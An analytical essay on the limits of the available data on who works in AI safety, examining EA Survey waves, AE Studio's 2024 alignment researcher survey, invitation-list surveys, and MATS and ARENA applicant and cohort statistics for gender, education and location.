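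The number of women fell by 47% and the number of men by 39%, so the share of women dropped by three points. Chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large in random samples. But these samples are opt-in, so a modest change in who saw the link could explain the whole drop. Women would only have to become about 13% less likely, relative to men, to end up in the data.

There is some evidence of such a change. The share of respondents who first heard of EA through *Astral Codex Ten* nearly doubled between the two waves, from 4.4% to 8.4%, and that group is mostly men. By a rough calculation, its growth would lower the overall share of women by about 0.6 percentage points, a fifth of the drop. The rest of the drop could be a real change in the community or the effect of some other channel.

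The two waves also consist mostly of different people. Rethink Priorities can link the answers of respondents who log in or give the same email address each time, and over 90% of respondents in each wave logged in or gave an address. Around three-quarters of the 2022 respondents it could have linked don't appear in the 2024 data. Some have presumably left EA, while others may have ignored the survey or changed their email address. Left-leaning respondents were about as likely as centrists to be missing from the 2024 data, but more than a quarter of those who returned had moved to the center-left. Linked answers can't separate recruitment from response for gender as they can for politics, because few people change their gender.

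### From EA to AI safety

No wave of the EA Survey has a published breakdown by gender, ethnicity or location of the respondents who work on AI. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* lists reports on demographics, geography, causes, how people get involved and community matters, but none on AI workers. The data may well allow such a breakdown. In a reply to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which used a separate EA sample collected by the company AE Studio, Rethink Priorities identified more than 500 respondents in its own survey data who worked at EA organizations and 800 who did direct work on a cause. It also offers to run custom analyses.

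Most respondents can't be AI safety workers. In 2024, 28.7% said their main way of doing good was to work full time on an important cause, and another 8.6% worked on one part time. These figures cover every cause, so even if all of these people worked on AI, they would be little more than a third of the sample. Concern about AI is much more common. Ballan reports that around 70% rated AI risks as a top or near-top priority.

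The 2019 wave covered AI work in the most detail. Rethink Charity asked respondents in which fields they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of the 1,206 who answered, 103 chose machine learning and 13 chose technical AI safety. Yet AI risk was among the causes that respondents most often said they were working on or studying. The field was young, and many of those people were probably students or recent arrivals. A gender breakdown of the 13 would have been nearly useless, because if three of them had been women, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of women would run from 8% to 50%.

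Without a direct breakdown, an analyst could try to use career paths instead. The 2024 results show the percentages of men and women who chose each path as their main strategy for having an impact. The last column below combines those percentages with the numbers of men and women in the sample, excluding other genders and assuming that men and women answered the question at the same rate.

| Main career strategy | Men who chose it | Women who chose it | Women among those on this path |
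|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money to donate | 17.2% | 9.9% | 18% |
| Research | 20.2% | 14.0% | 21% |
| Building organizations | 7.8% | 13.0% | 39% |
| Community building | 5.0% | 8.5% | 39% |
| Communication | 4.1% | 7.5% | 41% |
| All respondents | – | – | 28% |

About 21% of people in AI safety would be women if all of them were researchers and AI researchers resembled EA researchers in general. Including the people who run training programs and recruit staff would raise the figure. But the research category also covers economists who study poverty and biologists who study pandemics, and the published data don't separate them from AI researchers. Technical AI work may be less gender-balanced than research as a whole, since 33% of men but only 10% of women had a background in software engineering in 2019.

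Employment at EA organizations shows the opposite pattern. According to David Moss, who oversees the survey, 36.9% of people working at EA organizations in the 2024 data were women or non-binary, compared with 29.1% of other respondents. In 2019 Rethink Charity found no significant link between gender and working at an EA organization, so either the staff or the sample has changed since then. Both results cover EA organizations working on any cause, and an engineer on an AI company's safety team might not count as working at an EA organization.

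Engagement is an imperfect substitute for data on who works in AI safety. It is associated with both direct work and concern about AI: among highly engaged respondents in 2024, 42.4% worked full time on a cause, compared with 11.7% of the less engaged, and the highly engaged gave AI risks higher priority. But selecting for engagement also changes who is in the sample, so a pattern in the whole community can disappear in the part closest to AI safety. In the 2020 wave, Rethink Priorities found that women and non-binary respondents were more supportive than men of causes such as global poverty at every level of engagement, but support for causes aimed at the long-term future, which include AI risk, didn't differ by gender among the more engaged.

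Counting only respondents at the top level of engagement would also raise the UK's share of the sample from 13.5% to about 20% and lower the US share from 34% to about 30%. This is because 41% of UK respondents put themselves at that level, compared with 24% in the US. The change might bring the figures closer to the geography of AI safety, or it might just reflect the many EA organizations in Oxford and London. The description of the top level includes a job at an EA-aligned organization as an example, so it partly measures where people work within EA. It will tend to miss a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who has no interest in the movement.

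In 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on AI or other problems that could affect the long-term future. The sample was about a tenth the size of that year's EA Survey, according to Rose. About 44% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of 15 top-ranked universities, compared with about 15% in the 2019 EA Survey. Their fields of study were closer to those of the EA community, as 68% had studied science, engineering or mathematics, compared with between 60% and 70% in the EA Survey. Assuming that AI safety workers resemble the EA community would therefore have been roughly right for field of study but badly wrong for university attended. Rose acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the funder could only choose people it knew of.

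None of these substitutes cover the part of the field outside EA, and its size is unclear. The funder's next survey, in 2023, went to 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each named the four most important influences on their career. Asya Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an EA Global or EAGx conference. These figures are high for a handful of programs, but they don't show what share of the field belongs to EA, because a funder with close ties to the movement picked the respondents, and people can owe their careers to a university group without considering themselves part of EA.

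Even a perfect EA Survey with a full breakdown by cause could not determine what share of AI safety workers are women, because it would not cover workers outside EA. Suppose that half of all AI safety workers are in EA and that 21% of that half are women. Women would then make up about 16% of the field if they are 10% of the other half, and about 31% if they are 40% of it.

### LessWrong readers and conference attendees

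In the 2019 EA Survey, 4% of respondents who were members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, had at least three years' experience in technical AI safety, compared with 1% of all respondents. LessWrong also has its own reader survey. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 82.7% of the forum's respondents were non-Hispanic White, 51.1% lived in the United States and 10.8% lived in the United Kingdom. These figures describe readers in general, not only those who work in AI safety.

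They also come from only 186 people. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports that the survey received 3,083 responses in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. Readership is unlikely to have fallen by 98% in four years, so much of the change must come from how the organizers ran and promoted the survey. In 2023 Screwtape, the pseudonymous organizer, advertised it in one place after another and tracked how many responses arrived over the next day or two. The 2025 plan, in *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments*, allotted ten questions to sex and gender and three to work and education combined.

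The available evidence on gender and AI work at EA conferences is indirect. In the 2024 EA Survey, 24.9% of highly engaged respondents said that EA Global was important in getting them involved, compared with 3.3% of less engaged respondents. Women were more likely than men to mention the regional EAGx conferences (19.2% vs. 13.2%). A list of attendees would therefore overrepresent the most committed part of the community, and its share of women could depend on the conference.

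## Surveys of AI safety researchers

A few organizers have surveyed AI safety researchers directly instead of looking for them within the EA community. The most cited of these surveys is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed technical researchers in *alignment*, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Among the about 125 people who answered, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one.

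### AE Studio's 2024 survey

AE Studio's *Survey for alignment researchers!*, a LessWrong post, linked to a Google Form meant to take 10 to 15 minutes. For each alignment researcher who completed it, the company promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organization of the researcher's choice. It stopped donating for new responses on March 9. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, AE Studio recruited "virtually all" respondents to this survey and a parallel one for EA members by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

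A reader asked whether someone who had taken an introductory course, or was attending a training program, counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that the form had places to indicate this, and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to respond. This is a very loose form of self-identification. A footnote sets a stricter rule for donations, limiting them to researchers with current grant funding. Read literally, this rule would exclude a salaried researcher at Anthropic, though the list of donations refers simply to part-time and full-time researchers. AE Studio made 93 donations for this survey, so about 30 responses led to no donation, because the respondents either weren't eligible or answered too late.

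Most respondents were under 30. About 75% had done alignment work for more than a year, but only around 40% for two years or more. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. The write-up doesn't break the sample down by country or ethnicity.

The survey also found that 18% of respondents were leading or helping to lead an alignment organization. That is about 22 of 124 people, a sample size the authors gave in a comment. The share would be surprisingly high if most respondents worked for large employers, so either the sample leaned toward very small organizations or leaders were unusually willing to answer.

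### How much the gender figure can bear

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports nine men for every woman and also describes the sample as 84% male. If the other 16% were all women, the ratio would be only about five to one. Both figures can be right if about 9% of respondents were women and 7% had another gender or gave none. In a sample of 124, that would be roughly 104 men, 12 women and 8 others.

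Of the 116 men and women, 12 were women, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 6% to 17% for the share of women. A true share near either end of that range could have produced this result by chance.

Allowing for unequal response between men and women widens the range. If women were two-thirds as likely as men to end up in the data, the corrected interval would be 9% to 24%. If they were one and a half times as likely, it would be 4% to 12%. Leaving aside sampling error, the true share would be 20% if women were 44% as likely as men to see and complete the survey. That difference is large but not implausible for a survey whose link circulated mainly on one forum.

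The survey's 124 respondents could be a fifth or more of the technical field, since the 2025 headcount found nearly 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work. This is a rough comparison because the headcount came later and many respondents may have worked outside the organizations it covered. If the respondents were a random sample of a fifth of the field, the interval would be about a tenth narrower than for a sample of the same size from a very large population, but nonresponse bias would remain.

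The parallel survey offers a partial check on response bias. Men outnumbered women by only two to one among its roughly 250 EA respondents, so about 33% were women. The gap between the two samples is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If women's chance of responding relative to men's was the same in both surveys, comparing the two ratios cancels out the bias, and alignment research really did have about 4.5 times as many men per woman as that part of EA. But AE Studio reached the two groups through different channels, and LessWrong's readership may well be more male than the EA Forum's.

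The authors also gave ratios by experience, after a comment from the training program MATS, whose latest applicants were about 28% women. They found about five men per woman when they split the sample at six months of experience, eight when they split it at one year, and about nine at further cutoffs. The five-to-one ratio must describe the newcomers, because the whole sample had too few women for it to describe everyone else. It might reflect a real change in who was entering the field, but only about 31 respondents had a year's experience or less, and at eight to one, three or four of them were women. The authors saw no major difference, which is reasonable given such small numbers.

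They were less cautious about differences of opinion, reporting that women were more likely than men to want alignment research to become multidisciplinary and slightly less likely to think it requires a technical background. These comparisons are based on responses from about a dozen women.

### Two respondents' doubts

Kai Williams wrote that they took the survey after someone promoted it in the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program. The camp's funding was in doubt, so Williams was "strongly motivated" by the $40 donation. Williams wasn't sure they had done enough research to count as an alignment researcher. They suspected that other respondents had also heard about the survey through the camp, since it was the charity respondents chose most often.

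The authors replied that only 7 of the 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp. They added that the camp had publicly appealed for money, which might explain its popularity, and that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work. This partly answers the worry. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations, so at least 30 people chose it without saying they were involved. Some may have read the appeal, while others may have belonged to the Slack workspace and given a different affiliation.

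Williams also found that the definition of a researcher affected the results. About 55% of respondents who had published a paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio published the anonymized answers to both surveys in the *alignment survey dashboard* repository. Anyone can therefore recompute the gender ratio using a stricter definition, though the sample would then include even fewer women.

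Another commenter had started the survey and given up. They found it long, disliked the compulsory questions and thought an unfamiliar company would put many researchers off. They also expected the people who finished to be more junior than the phrase "alignment researcher" suggests. The authors objected that one person's expectations are weak evidence of who responded. The authors also valued the donation at $160 per hour of a respondent's time, and pointed to the list of organizations where respondents worked, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and METR.

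That list names 24 different organizations (AI Safety Camp appears twice), but not Google DeepMind. An employer needed only one respondent to be listed. The funding and experience figures show that many respondents were working researchers, but they don't show that senior people were as likely to answer as junior ones. The gender ratios by experience weakly suggest that senior researchers were more often men. If senior researchers were also underrepresented, the survey overstated the share of women.

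### Two surveys of one community

AE Studio reported that its second sample, made up of EA members, rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. David Moss of Rethink Priorities objected that in the EA Survey, which has much larger samples, respondents rated animal welfare well below AI risk and global poverty only slightly above it.

AE Studio replied that it had sought people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, while the EA Survey includes many who are still choosing a cause or who mainly donate. Moss then looked at only two groups in the EA Survey data, employees of EA organizations and people doing direct work. Both groups ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. A more active sample should therefore have favored AI more than the whole community does, so the difference in activity couldn't explain AE Studio's result.

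Some of the disagreement may come from how the questions were worded. AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, and a respondent can call all of them very promising. Rethink Priorities asked how much priority or how many resources each should get. Moss accepted that this could account for part of the gap. AE Studio also cited Rethink Priorities' own finding that people dissatisfied with EA wanted more attention for animals and global health. Moss found this less convincing because the finding concerned only 38 people, of whom eight had mentioned animals and four global poverty. AE Studio's headline originally said that EA members had "lukewarm" views about causes aimed at the long-term future. It was eventually changed to say that they were not collectively aligned.

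Another possible explanation is the survey's design. AE Studio intended its EA form for people who did not do technical alignment research, which steered away many of the people most likely to rate AI highly. Rethink Priorities' subgroups include those people.

The donations also suggest that many respondents were animal advocates. Of the 164 donations respondents directed, 81 went to animal charities or the Animal Welfare Fund, including 31 to the Wild Animal Initiative. Only 22 went to a fund for the long-term future or to groups working on biosecurity. People don't always donate to the cause they work on, and respondents could choose only from AE Studio's list. But this pattern could arise if the link circulated among animal advocates, as the other link did in AI Safety Camp's Slack.

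The two organizations' results on gender are close. Women were about 33% of the men and women in AE Studio's EA sample, compared with 31% in the 2022 EA Survey and 28% in 2024. A sample can evidently resemble a larger one in its share of women and still differ sharply in what its members work on and believe. It could also resemble the larger one in other traits but differ in gender, so a plausible age or experience profile in the alignment sample is weak evidence that its gender ratio was right.

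### Surveys with an invitation list

Some organizers invited specific people instead of posting a public link. In August 2020, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* polled 135 safety and governance researchers, most of them at well-known organizations, and 75 replied (56%). In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI issues. His post *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* reports 44 responses (about 38%).

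Both surveys were about risks from AI rather than the makeup of the field. An invitation list could still help with measuring demographics, because the organizer knows who didn't answer. If women were 20% of the people on a list and 12% of those who replied, the organizer could estimate how much less often women responded and correct for it. AE Studio used an open link, so it couldn't do this.

An invitation list can leave people out, and some invited groups may not respond. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports that no respondent to Bensinger's survey marked DeepMind as their affiliation. DeepMind researchers may not have taken part, or they may have preferred not to name their employer. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) covered 17 people, whom the interviewer chose for their varied opinions and backgrounds, their seniority and how easy they were to reach. Even complete demographic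 data on these people would mostly reflect the interviewer's choices. The interviewer also approached some MIRI staff, but none were available, although other interviewees criticized the institute.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. The paper reports that 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge, England. The percentages for the four job groups all fit a total of 86 people, so about 25 respondents probably skipped that question and only eight identified as safety researchers. The average opinions reported for this group are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that seven people answered those questions. With so few respondents, the averages are very weak evidence of what safety researchers in general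 think.

The invitation can also affect who answers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers at large. The organizers emailed published authors without revealing the specific topic and offered a $50 reward. The 582 participants were 6.2% of those who received the invitation. People who already care about AI safety may be more likely to answer an invitation that mentions it.

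### People entering the field

AI Safety Support, an organization that helped people start safety careers, ran a broad survey of people interested in AI safety in early 2021. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, had its own survey, announced on LessWrong. An analyst later obtained data from both to find out what was keeping people out of the field.

The analyst divided AI Safety Support's respondents by whether they worked in industry or academia. The question about what would help them had 89 answers from industry and 31 from academia, but only 38 and 27 people answered a question about what information they lacked. Industry's share of respondents therefore fell from 74% to 58% between the two questions. Anyone using such data to describe a community's background needs to check how many people answered each item.

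The course's survey had 61 responses. Respondents usually planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next. Both surveys describe people who wanted to enter AI safety in its earlier years. The published analysis has no breakdown by gender or country, so it does not show whether women were more common among these newcomers than among established researchers at the time.

### Recent surveys

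In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people working on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees before the event. The published results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. They include forecasts, estimates of existential risk and opinions on where to direct resources, but nothing on gender, nationality or career background. They also don't include the number of people invited to respond, which is needed to calculate a response rate.

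The organizers described respondents as leaders and key thinkers in the AI safety and existential risk communities. One critic replied that the invitations favored people with similar views, who represented perhaps 30% of thinking on these subjects. Another listed five schools of thought outside that group, and an attendee estimated that about half of them were fairly well represented. The organizers conceded that the event selected for concern about existential risk but thought the critic overstated the effect on the results.

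In July 2026, CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, published *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, which was open to anyone on the EA Forum. A panel of researchers had already answered most of the same questions. According to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, the forum polls received 1,444 votes over 15 questions, or about 96 per question. CaML did not collect demographic information.

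CaML named its 14 panelists, and a reader pointed out that around half of them worked on animals, digital sentience or extreme suffering. CaML agreed the criticism was fair. It had also tried to widen the forum sample by promoting the polls on LessWrong and in an open thread of *Astral Codex Ten*. That blog has brought mostly men into EA, so recruiting through it could make a sample more male while broadening its range of opinion.

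*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., August 2026) has much better information about respondents' backgrounds. It surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of an International Association for Safe & Ethical AI conference, choosing people with at least one published paper or a senior position. They found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Respondents had to regard their own work as relevant to safe and ethical AI, and were not paid.

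Bo and colleagues asked respondents where they primarily worked, not where they came from. Of the 93 respondents, 44 worked in North America, 41 in Europe and 8 (about 9%) elsewhere. The Wilson interval for the share working elsewhere is 4% to 16%. The intervals for North America (37% to 57%) and Europe (34% to 54%) overlap so much that the survey can't show which has more researchers.

About 71% were academics or students, while only seven people worked in industry and two in government. The recruitment method could explain much of this. Someone on an AI company's safety team may have little reason to attend an academic conference, and the searches for paper authors would tend to find more academics. By subject, there were 32 technical researchers, 26 who studied AI's interaction with people and society, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy or ethics. This split is even less informative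 about the field as a whole, because Bo and colleagues deliberately looked for more people in underrepresented areas.

Bo and colleagues' figures for respondents' experience aren't comparable with AE Studio's. Bo and colleagues report an average of 4.4 years in AI safety and ethics research, much higher than AE Studio's figure, but their questionnaire asked about research on "AI or AI-related topics". A machine learning professor who took up safety last year could truthfully answer ten years.

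The questionnaire covers education, sector, role and country, but not gender or ethnicity.

| Survey | Who could answer | Responses | Background information in the published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Support, 2021 | People interested in AI safety | At least 120 on one question | Industry or academia |
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 people contacted individually | 44 | Affiliation; technical or strategy work |
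| AE Studio, 2024 | Anyone associated with alignment who saw the link | About 125 | Gender, age, politics, experience, role, some employers |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 people contacted by email | 111, including about 8 safety researchers | Type of job |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | People invited to the event | 59 published | None |
| CaML, 2026 | A chosen panel, then anyone on the EA Forum | 14 panelists; about 96 votes per forum question | Panelists' names and affiliations |
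| Bo and colleagues, 2026 | Mainly attendees of one conference | 93 | Region, education, sector, role, experience |

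## Applicant and cohort figures from training programs

Training programs often have better records than survey organizers. A program knows how many people applied, whom it rejected and who attended, and its applicants have a good reason to finish the form. MATS, a full-time research fellowship in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks. Detailed figures exist for its recent cohorts, including 3,435 applications that state the applicant's gender. Most of these applicants were trying to enter the field or had only just entered it, so the figures describe inflow to the field rather than its existing workforce.

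### From hearing of a program to working in the field

Many people hear of a program, fewer apply, fewer still reach the final round, and only some of those become fellows and eventually alumni. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives most of the numbers below for cohort 10, which ran in summer 2026. The last row comes from MATS's *Summer 2026* page. A *stream* is a research group led by one or more mentors.

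| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Heard of the program | Unknown | – |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream gave them a test or interview, or ranked them | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Planned number of fellows | 120 | 5.4% |

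A program's outreach largely determines who can enter its data, and nobody has a list of the people who heard of MATS and didn't apply. ARENA, a four-to-five-week machine learning bootcamp in London, advertises in what it calls "relatively narrow channels", such as the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety Slack groups and its own mailing list. Its applicants will tend to resemble the people already in those channels, as would respondents to a survey posted there.

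Applicant figures reflect who can take part in a program as well as who wants to. MATS normally asks for 40 hours a week and strongly encourages people to attend in person. It sponsors visas for the United States but not for its London office. The organizers of TARA, a 14-week part-time program, argue in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* that such conditions shut out many skilled engineers who can't leave their jobs or families to spend months overseas. If women or people in certain countries are more often in that position, MATS's applicant data will underrepresent them, even if the form is accurate.

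Who becomes a fellow also depends on what mentors want in a given round. In cohort 10, 76% of applicants selected the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models, but 85% of offers went to people who had selected it (applicants could select several tracks). Alumni are the closest match to the workforce, although some never take a job in the field and others have since left it.

### Where the MATS figures come from

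The gender counts come from MATS (2026), an analysis of the fellowship's selection process generated on May 10, 2026. It has no named author and appeared on a stand-alone website rather than MATS's own. It presumably comes from inside the program, because it draws on application records, mentors' ratings and alumni surveys, and recommends changes for the autumn 2026 cohort. An AI assistant may have written part of it, since a note about a faulty form ends with "Saved to project memory". The tables are more reliable than the commentary, which contradicts them in several places.

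The analysis's totals match MATS's own pages where the two can be compared. Both the analysis and the program page list about 120 fellows and 100 mentors for cohort 10. Neither that page nor MATS's *Summer 2025* gives the number of applicants, but it can be estimated for summer 2025 from acceptance rates. MATS has said that it accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants for that cohort, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. With 98 fellows, that implies roughly 2,300 first-stage applicants and 1,400 who finished. The analysis includes 1,454 completed applications for the cohort, which is close to the estimate. It excludes the 800 or so people who did not finish, so its gender figures don't cover them.

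### Women's share of applications

MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* counts completed applications by gender, and *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the total for each cohort, including applications with no gender recorded. The table's percentages are calculated from these counts. The last column shows the lowest and highest possible shares of women among all completed applications, given how many don't state a gender.

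| Cohort | Completed applications | Gender recorded | Women among those recorded | Possible range among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (winter 2024–25) | 878 | 517 (59%) | 24.4% | 14–55% |
| 8 (summer 2025) | 1,454 | 845 (58%) | 27.0% | 16–58% |
| 9 (winter 2026) | 1,296 | 700 (54%) | 29.3% | 16–62% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | 1,373 (62%) | 31.3% | 19–57% |

The share of women rose by seven points over four cohorts. Chance could easily explain each step of two or three points, but would rarely produce the whole rise. MATS's commentary reports growth in the share of "Women and Non-binary applicants", which is true of the two groups combined, but the non-binary share fell from 2.7% to 1.8%.

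Earlier figures make the trend look less steady. In 2024, MATS reported the ratios of men to women for its fifth program, in winter 2023–24, and for applicants to the next program. The shares below exclude other genders.

| Group | Men per woman | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 mentors | 12 | 8% |
| Winter 2023–24 scholars (now called fellows) | 4 | 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 applicants | 4.6 | 18% |
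| Summer 2024 applicants | 2.6 | 28% |

Calculated the same way, the shares for cohorts 7 to 10 are 25%, 28%, 30% and 32%. The largest increase was between cohorts 7 and 8, both in 2024. Cohort 7, the first in the later series, had a lower share than cohort 6. The rise to cohort 10 is seven points from cohort 7 and four points from cohort 8 (summer 2024).

MATS had already published a gender ratio for applicants to its sixth cohort, in summer 2024, when the 2026 analysis omitted that cohort on the grounds that it "didn't collect demographics". The ratio may come from a separate form that few people filled in. MATS has also described the research interests of 719 applicants to the sixth and seventh cohorts who shared their gender. If these include all 517 from the seventh, only about 200 of the 1,184 people who completed applications for the sixth stated a gender.

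The mentors' ratio comes closer to describing the established field than the scholars' ratio does. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers had about nine men per woman, which is between the two. But the winter 2023–24 program had only about two dozen mentors, so a ratio of twelve to one means roughly two were women. MATS also selects its mentors. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 became mentors.

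The subjects a program offers can also affect its share of women. Among the 719 applicants, interest in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally) skewed most toward men, and interest in AI governance skewed most toward women. A program that adds policy places could therefore attract more women without any change in who applies for technical research. The autumn 2026 cohort is the first with tracks for biosecurity and for founding organizations, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, so comparisons with cohort 10 should separate the tracks if data for each track are available.

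### What the missing answers could hide

In cohort 10, 837 of 2,210 completed applications have no gender in the published counts. MATS drops any gender category with fewer than five people, but that can account for only a few of them. *Worst-case bounds* show how much the missing answers could matter. The lower bound assumes that none of these applicants are women, and the upper bound assumes that all of them are:

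lowest share = women recorded / all applicants = 430/2,210 = 19%

highest share = (women recorded + answers missing) / all applicants = 1,267/2,210 = 57%

The gap between the bounds always equals the fraction of applicants who left the question blank, here 38 percentage points. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't narrow with more applicants, only with a higher response rate. But the bounds require no assumption about who left the question blank.

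Both extremes seem unlikely because they require women and other applicants to have answered the same form at very different rates. If women were 57% of applicants, every man and non-binary applicant stated a gender but only 34% of women did. If women were 19%, all of them answered but only 53% of everyone else did. The share of applicants with no recorded gender is also fairly similar across cohorts, between 38% and 46%, which suggests a routine cause such as an optional question. If women make up between 20% and 40% of the applicants with no recorded gender, they are between 27% and 35% of all cohort 10 applicants.

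The trend is less certain than the level, because a change in who answers the gender question could produce it. If women made up 28% of applicants in both cohort 7 and cohort 10, the published shares would require the fraction of women stating their gender to rise from 51% to 69%, and the fraction of other applicants doing so to fall from 62% to 59%. That would be a large shift, but a redesigned form might cause it. MATS took the gender answers from differently labeled columns in cohort 7, in cohorts 8 and 9, and in cohort 10, so the question may have changed or moved. Cohorts 8 and 9 apparently used the same kind of column, and the rise between them was 2.3 points, well within what chance could produce. The share of women among applicants probably rose, but it is unclear by how much.

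Race is harder to study. MATS warns that many answers are missing for cohort 9 and that most groups are too small for reliable comparisons.

### Men's and women's chances of passing

The same analysis compares how often men and women cleared what MATS calls the mentors' bar. The ranges in parentheses are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Cohort | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women among all who passed |
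|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.2% (5.9–11.4%) | 11.1% (6.7–17.8%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| 8 | 7.0% (5.2–9.4%) | 5.3% (3.0–9.0%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| 9 | 9.3% (7.0–12.2%) | 10.2% (6.8–15.2%) | 21 of 68 (31%) |
| 10 | 8.3% (6.7–10.2%) | 7.0% (4.9–9.8%) | 30 of 107 (28%) |

Women passed at a higher rate than men in two of the four cohorts and at a lower rate in the other two. Overall, 8.2% of men's applications and 7.8% of women's passed. The data include only 70 non-binary applicants, seven of whom passed.

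MATS concludes from the overlapping intervals that outcomes are broadly comparable. Overlap is a weak test, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. Calculated directly, the 95% interval for the difference in cohort 10 runs from about four percentage points in men's favor to two in women's. With pass rates of 7% or 8%, a four-point gap would be large. The data show no consistent difference, but they can't rule out one that would matter to applicants. They also don't show whether the selection is fair, because men and women may have applied with different experience or to different tracks.

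"Passed" may not mean the same thing in every cohort. MATS expected to accept 80 scholars for cohort 7. If successful applicants stated their gender as often as everyone else (59%), about 47 of them should appear in the table, and 47 do. The same calculation for cohort 8, which had 98 fellows, gives 57, and the table has 56. So in those cohorts, passing seems to mean getting a place. For cohort 10, the calculation gives 78 if passing means receiving an offer and 117 if it means being ranked by a stream. The actual number is 107, closer to the second. MATS acknowledges using a stand-in for the outcome in the two earlier cohorts.

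If the meaning of "passed" did change, the pass rates for men and women can still be compared within a cohort, but comparisons between cohorts are doubtful. The group that passed in cohort 10, which was 28% women, would then include people on the waiting list, so the share of women among the actual fellows could be different.

### A changed form that looks like a trend

The education figures contain a much clearer warning than the gender figures.

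| Cohort | No college | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctoral | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 98% |
| 7 | 2% | 38% | 34% | 24% | 98% |
| 8 | 2% | 36% | 33% | 27% | 98% |
| 9 | 2% | 35% | 36% | 28% | 101% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% | 32% | 8% | 75% |

The doctoral share rises for four cohorts and then falls by 20 points in cohort 10. Missing data may explain the drop, because the bachelor's and master's shares barely change and the four education levels in that cohort add up to only 75% of applicants. The doctoral share is 8% if none of the missing applicants have doctorates and 33% if all of them do. The drop is therefore weak evidence that people with doctorates are losing interest in AI safety or that many more undergraduates are applying.

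The most likely explanation is that the new form treated unfinished degrees differently. Among scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort, 28% had a PhD or were in a PhD program, but only 10% had completed one. Switching from counting everyone in the first group to counting only completed PhDs would produce almost exactly the drop in the table. Doctoral students would then have been put in a category that the analysis didn't recognize. MATS doesn't confirm this, but it says that the question about current enrollment changed in cohort 10 and didn't exist in cohort 6.

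In MATS's table, the bachelor's share of applicants falls from 44% to 35%, and the doctoral share grows until the cohort in which a quarter of the answers are missing. Through cohort 9, applicants were becoming more academically qualified. MATS overlooks the missing answers in its commentary and reports the opposite trend, writing that the bachelor's share "has grown across cohorts" and that the doctoral share has "shrunk modestly".

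This break is visible in the sum because every applicant should have one of the four education levels. The gender percentages include only people with a recorded gender, so they always add up to 100%. To find a similar break there, an analyst has to compare the number of answers with the number of applicants.

### Figures from other programs

ARENA reports the gender of its participants. Its seventh round, in January and February 2026, had 10 women among 29 participants (34%), up from 6 of 27 (22%) in the sixth. These counts are exact, but they are weak evidence of a trend, because four people account for the whole increase and chance could easily produce a difference this large. ARENA listed this among two "significant" changes but gave no gender figures for the roughly 370 applications, so the increase could have come from more women applying or from a larger fraction of female applicants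 getting in.

Participant figures also leave out people who were selected but didn't attend. ARENA selected 34 people from the new applications and added four who had impressed it in earlier rounds. Nine of the 34 couldn't come, so the participant figures omit nearly a quarter of the 38 people selected. If caring duties or visa problems keep some groups away more than others, the participants won't be representative of those selected.

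ARENA reports that seven of its 29 participants (24%) had or were working toward a doctorate, twelve a master's and nine a bachelor's. Because these counts include current students, the 24% isn't comparable with MATS's 8% at doctoral level. ARENA's occupation counts add up to 30, presumably because one participant fits two categories.

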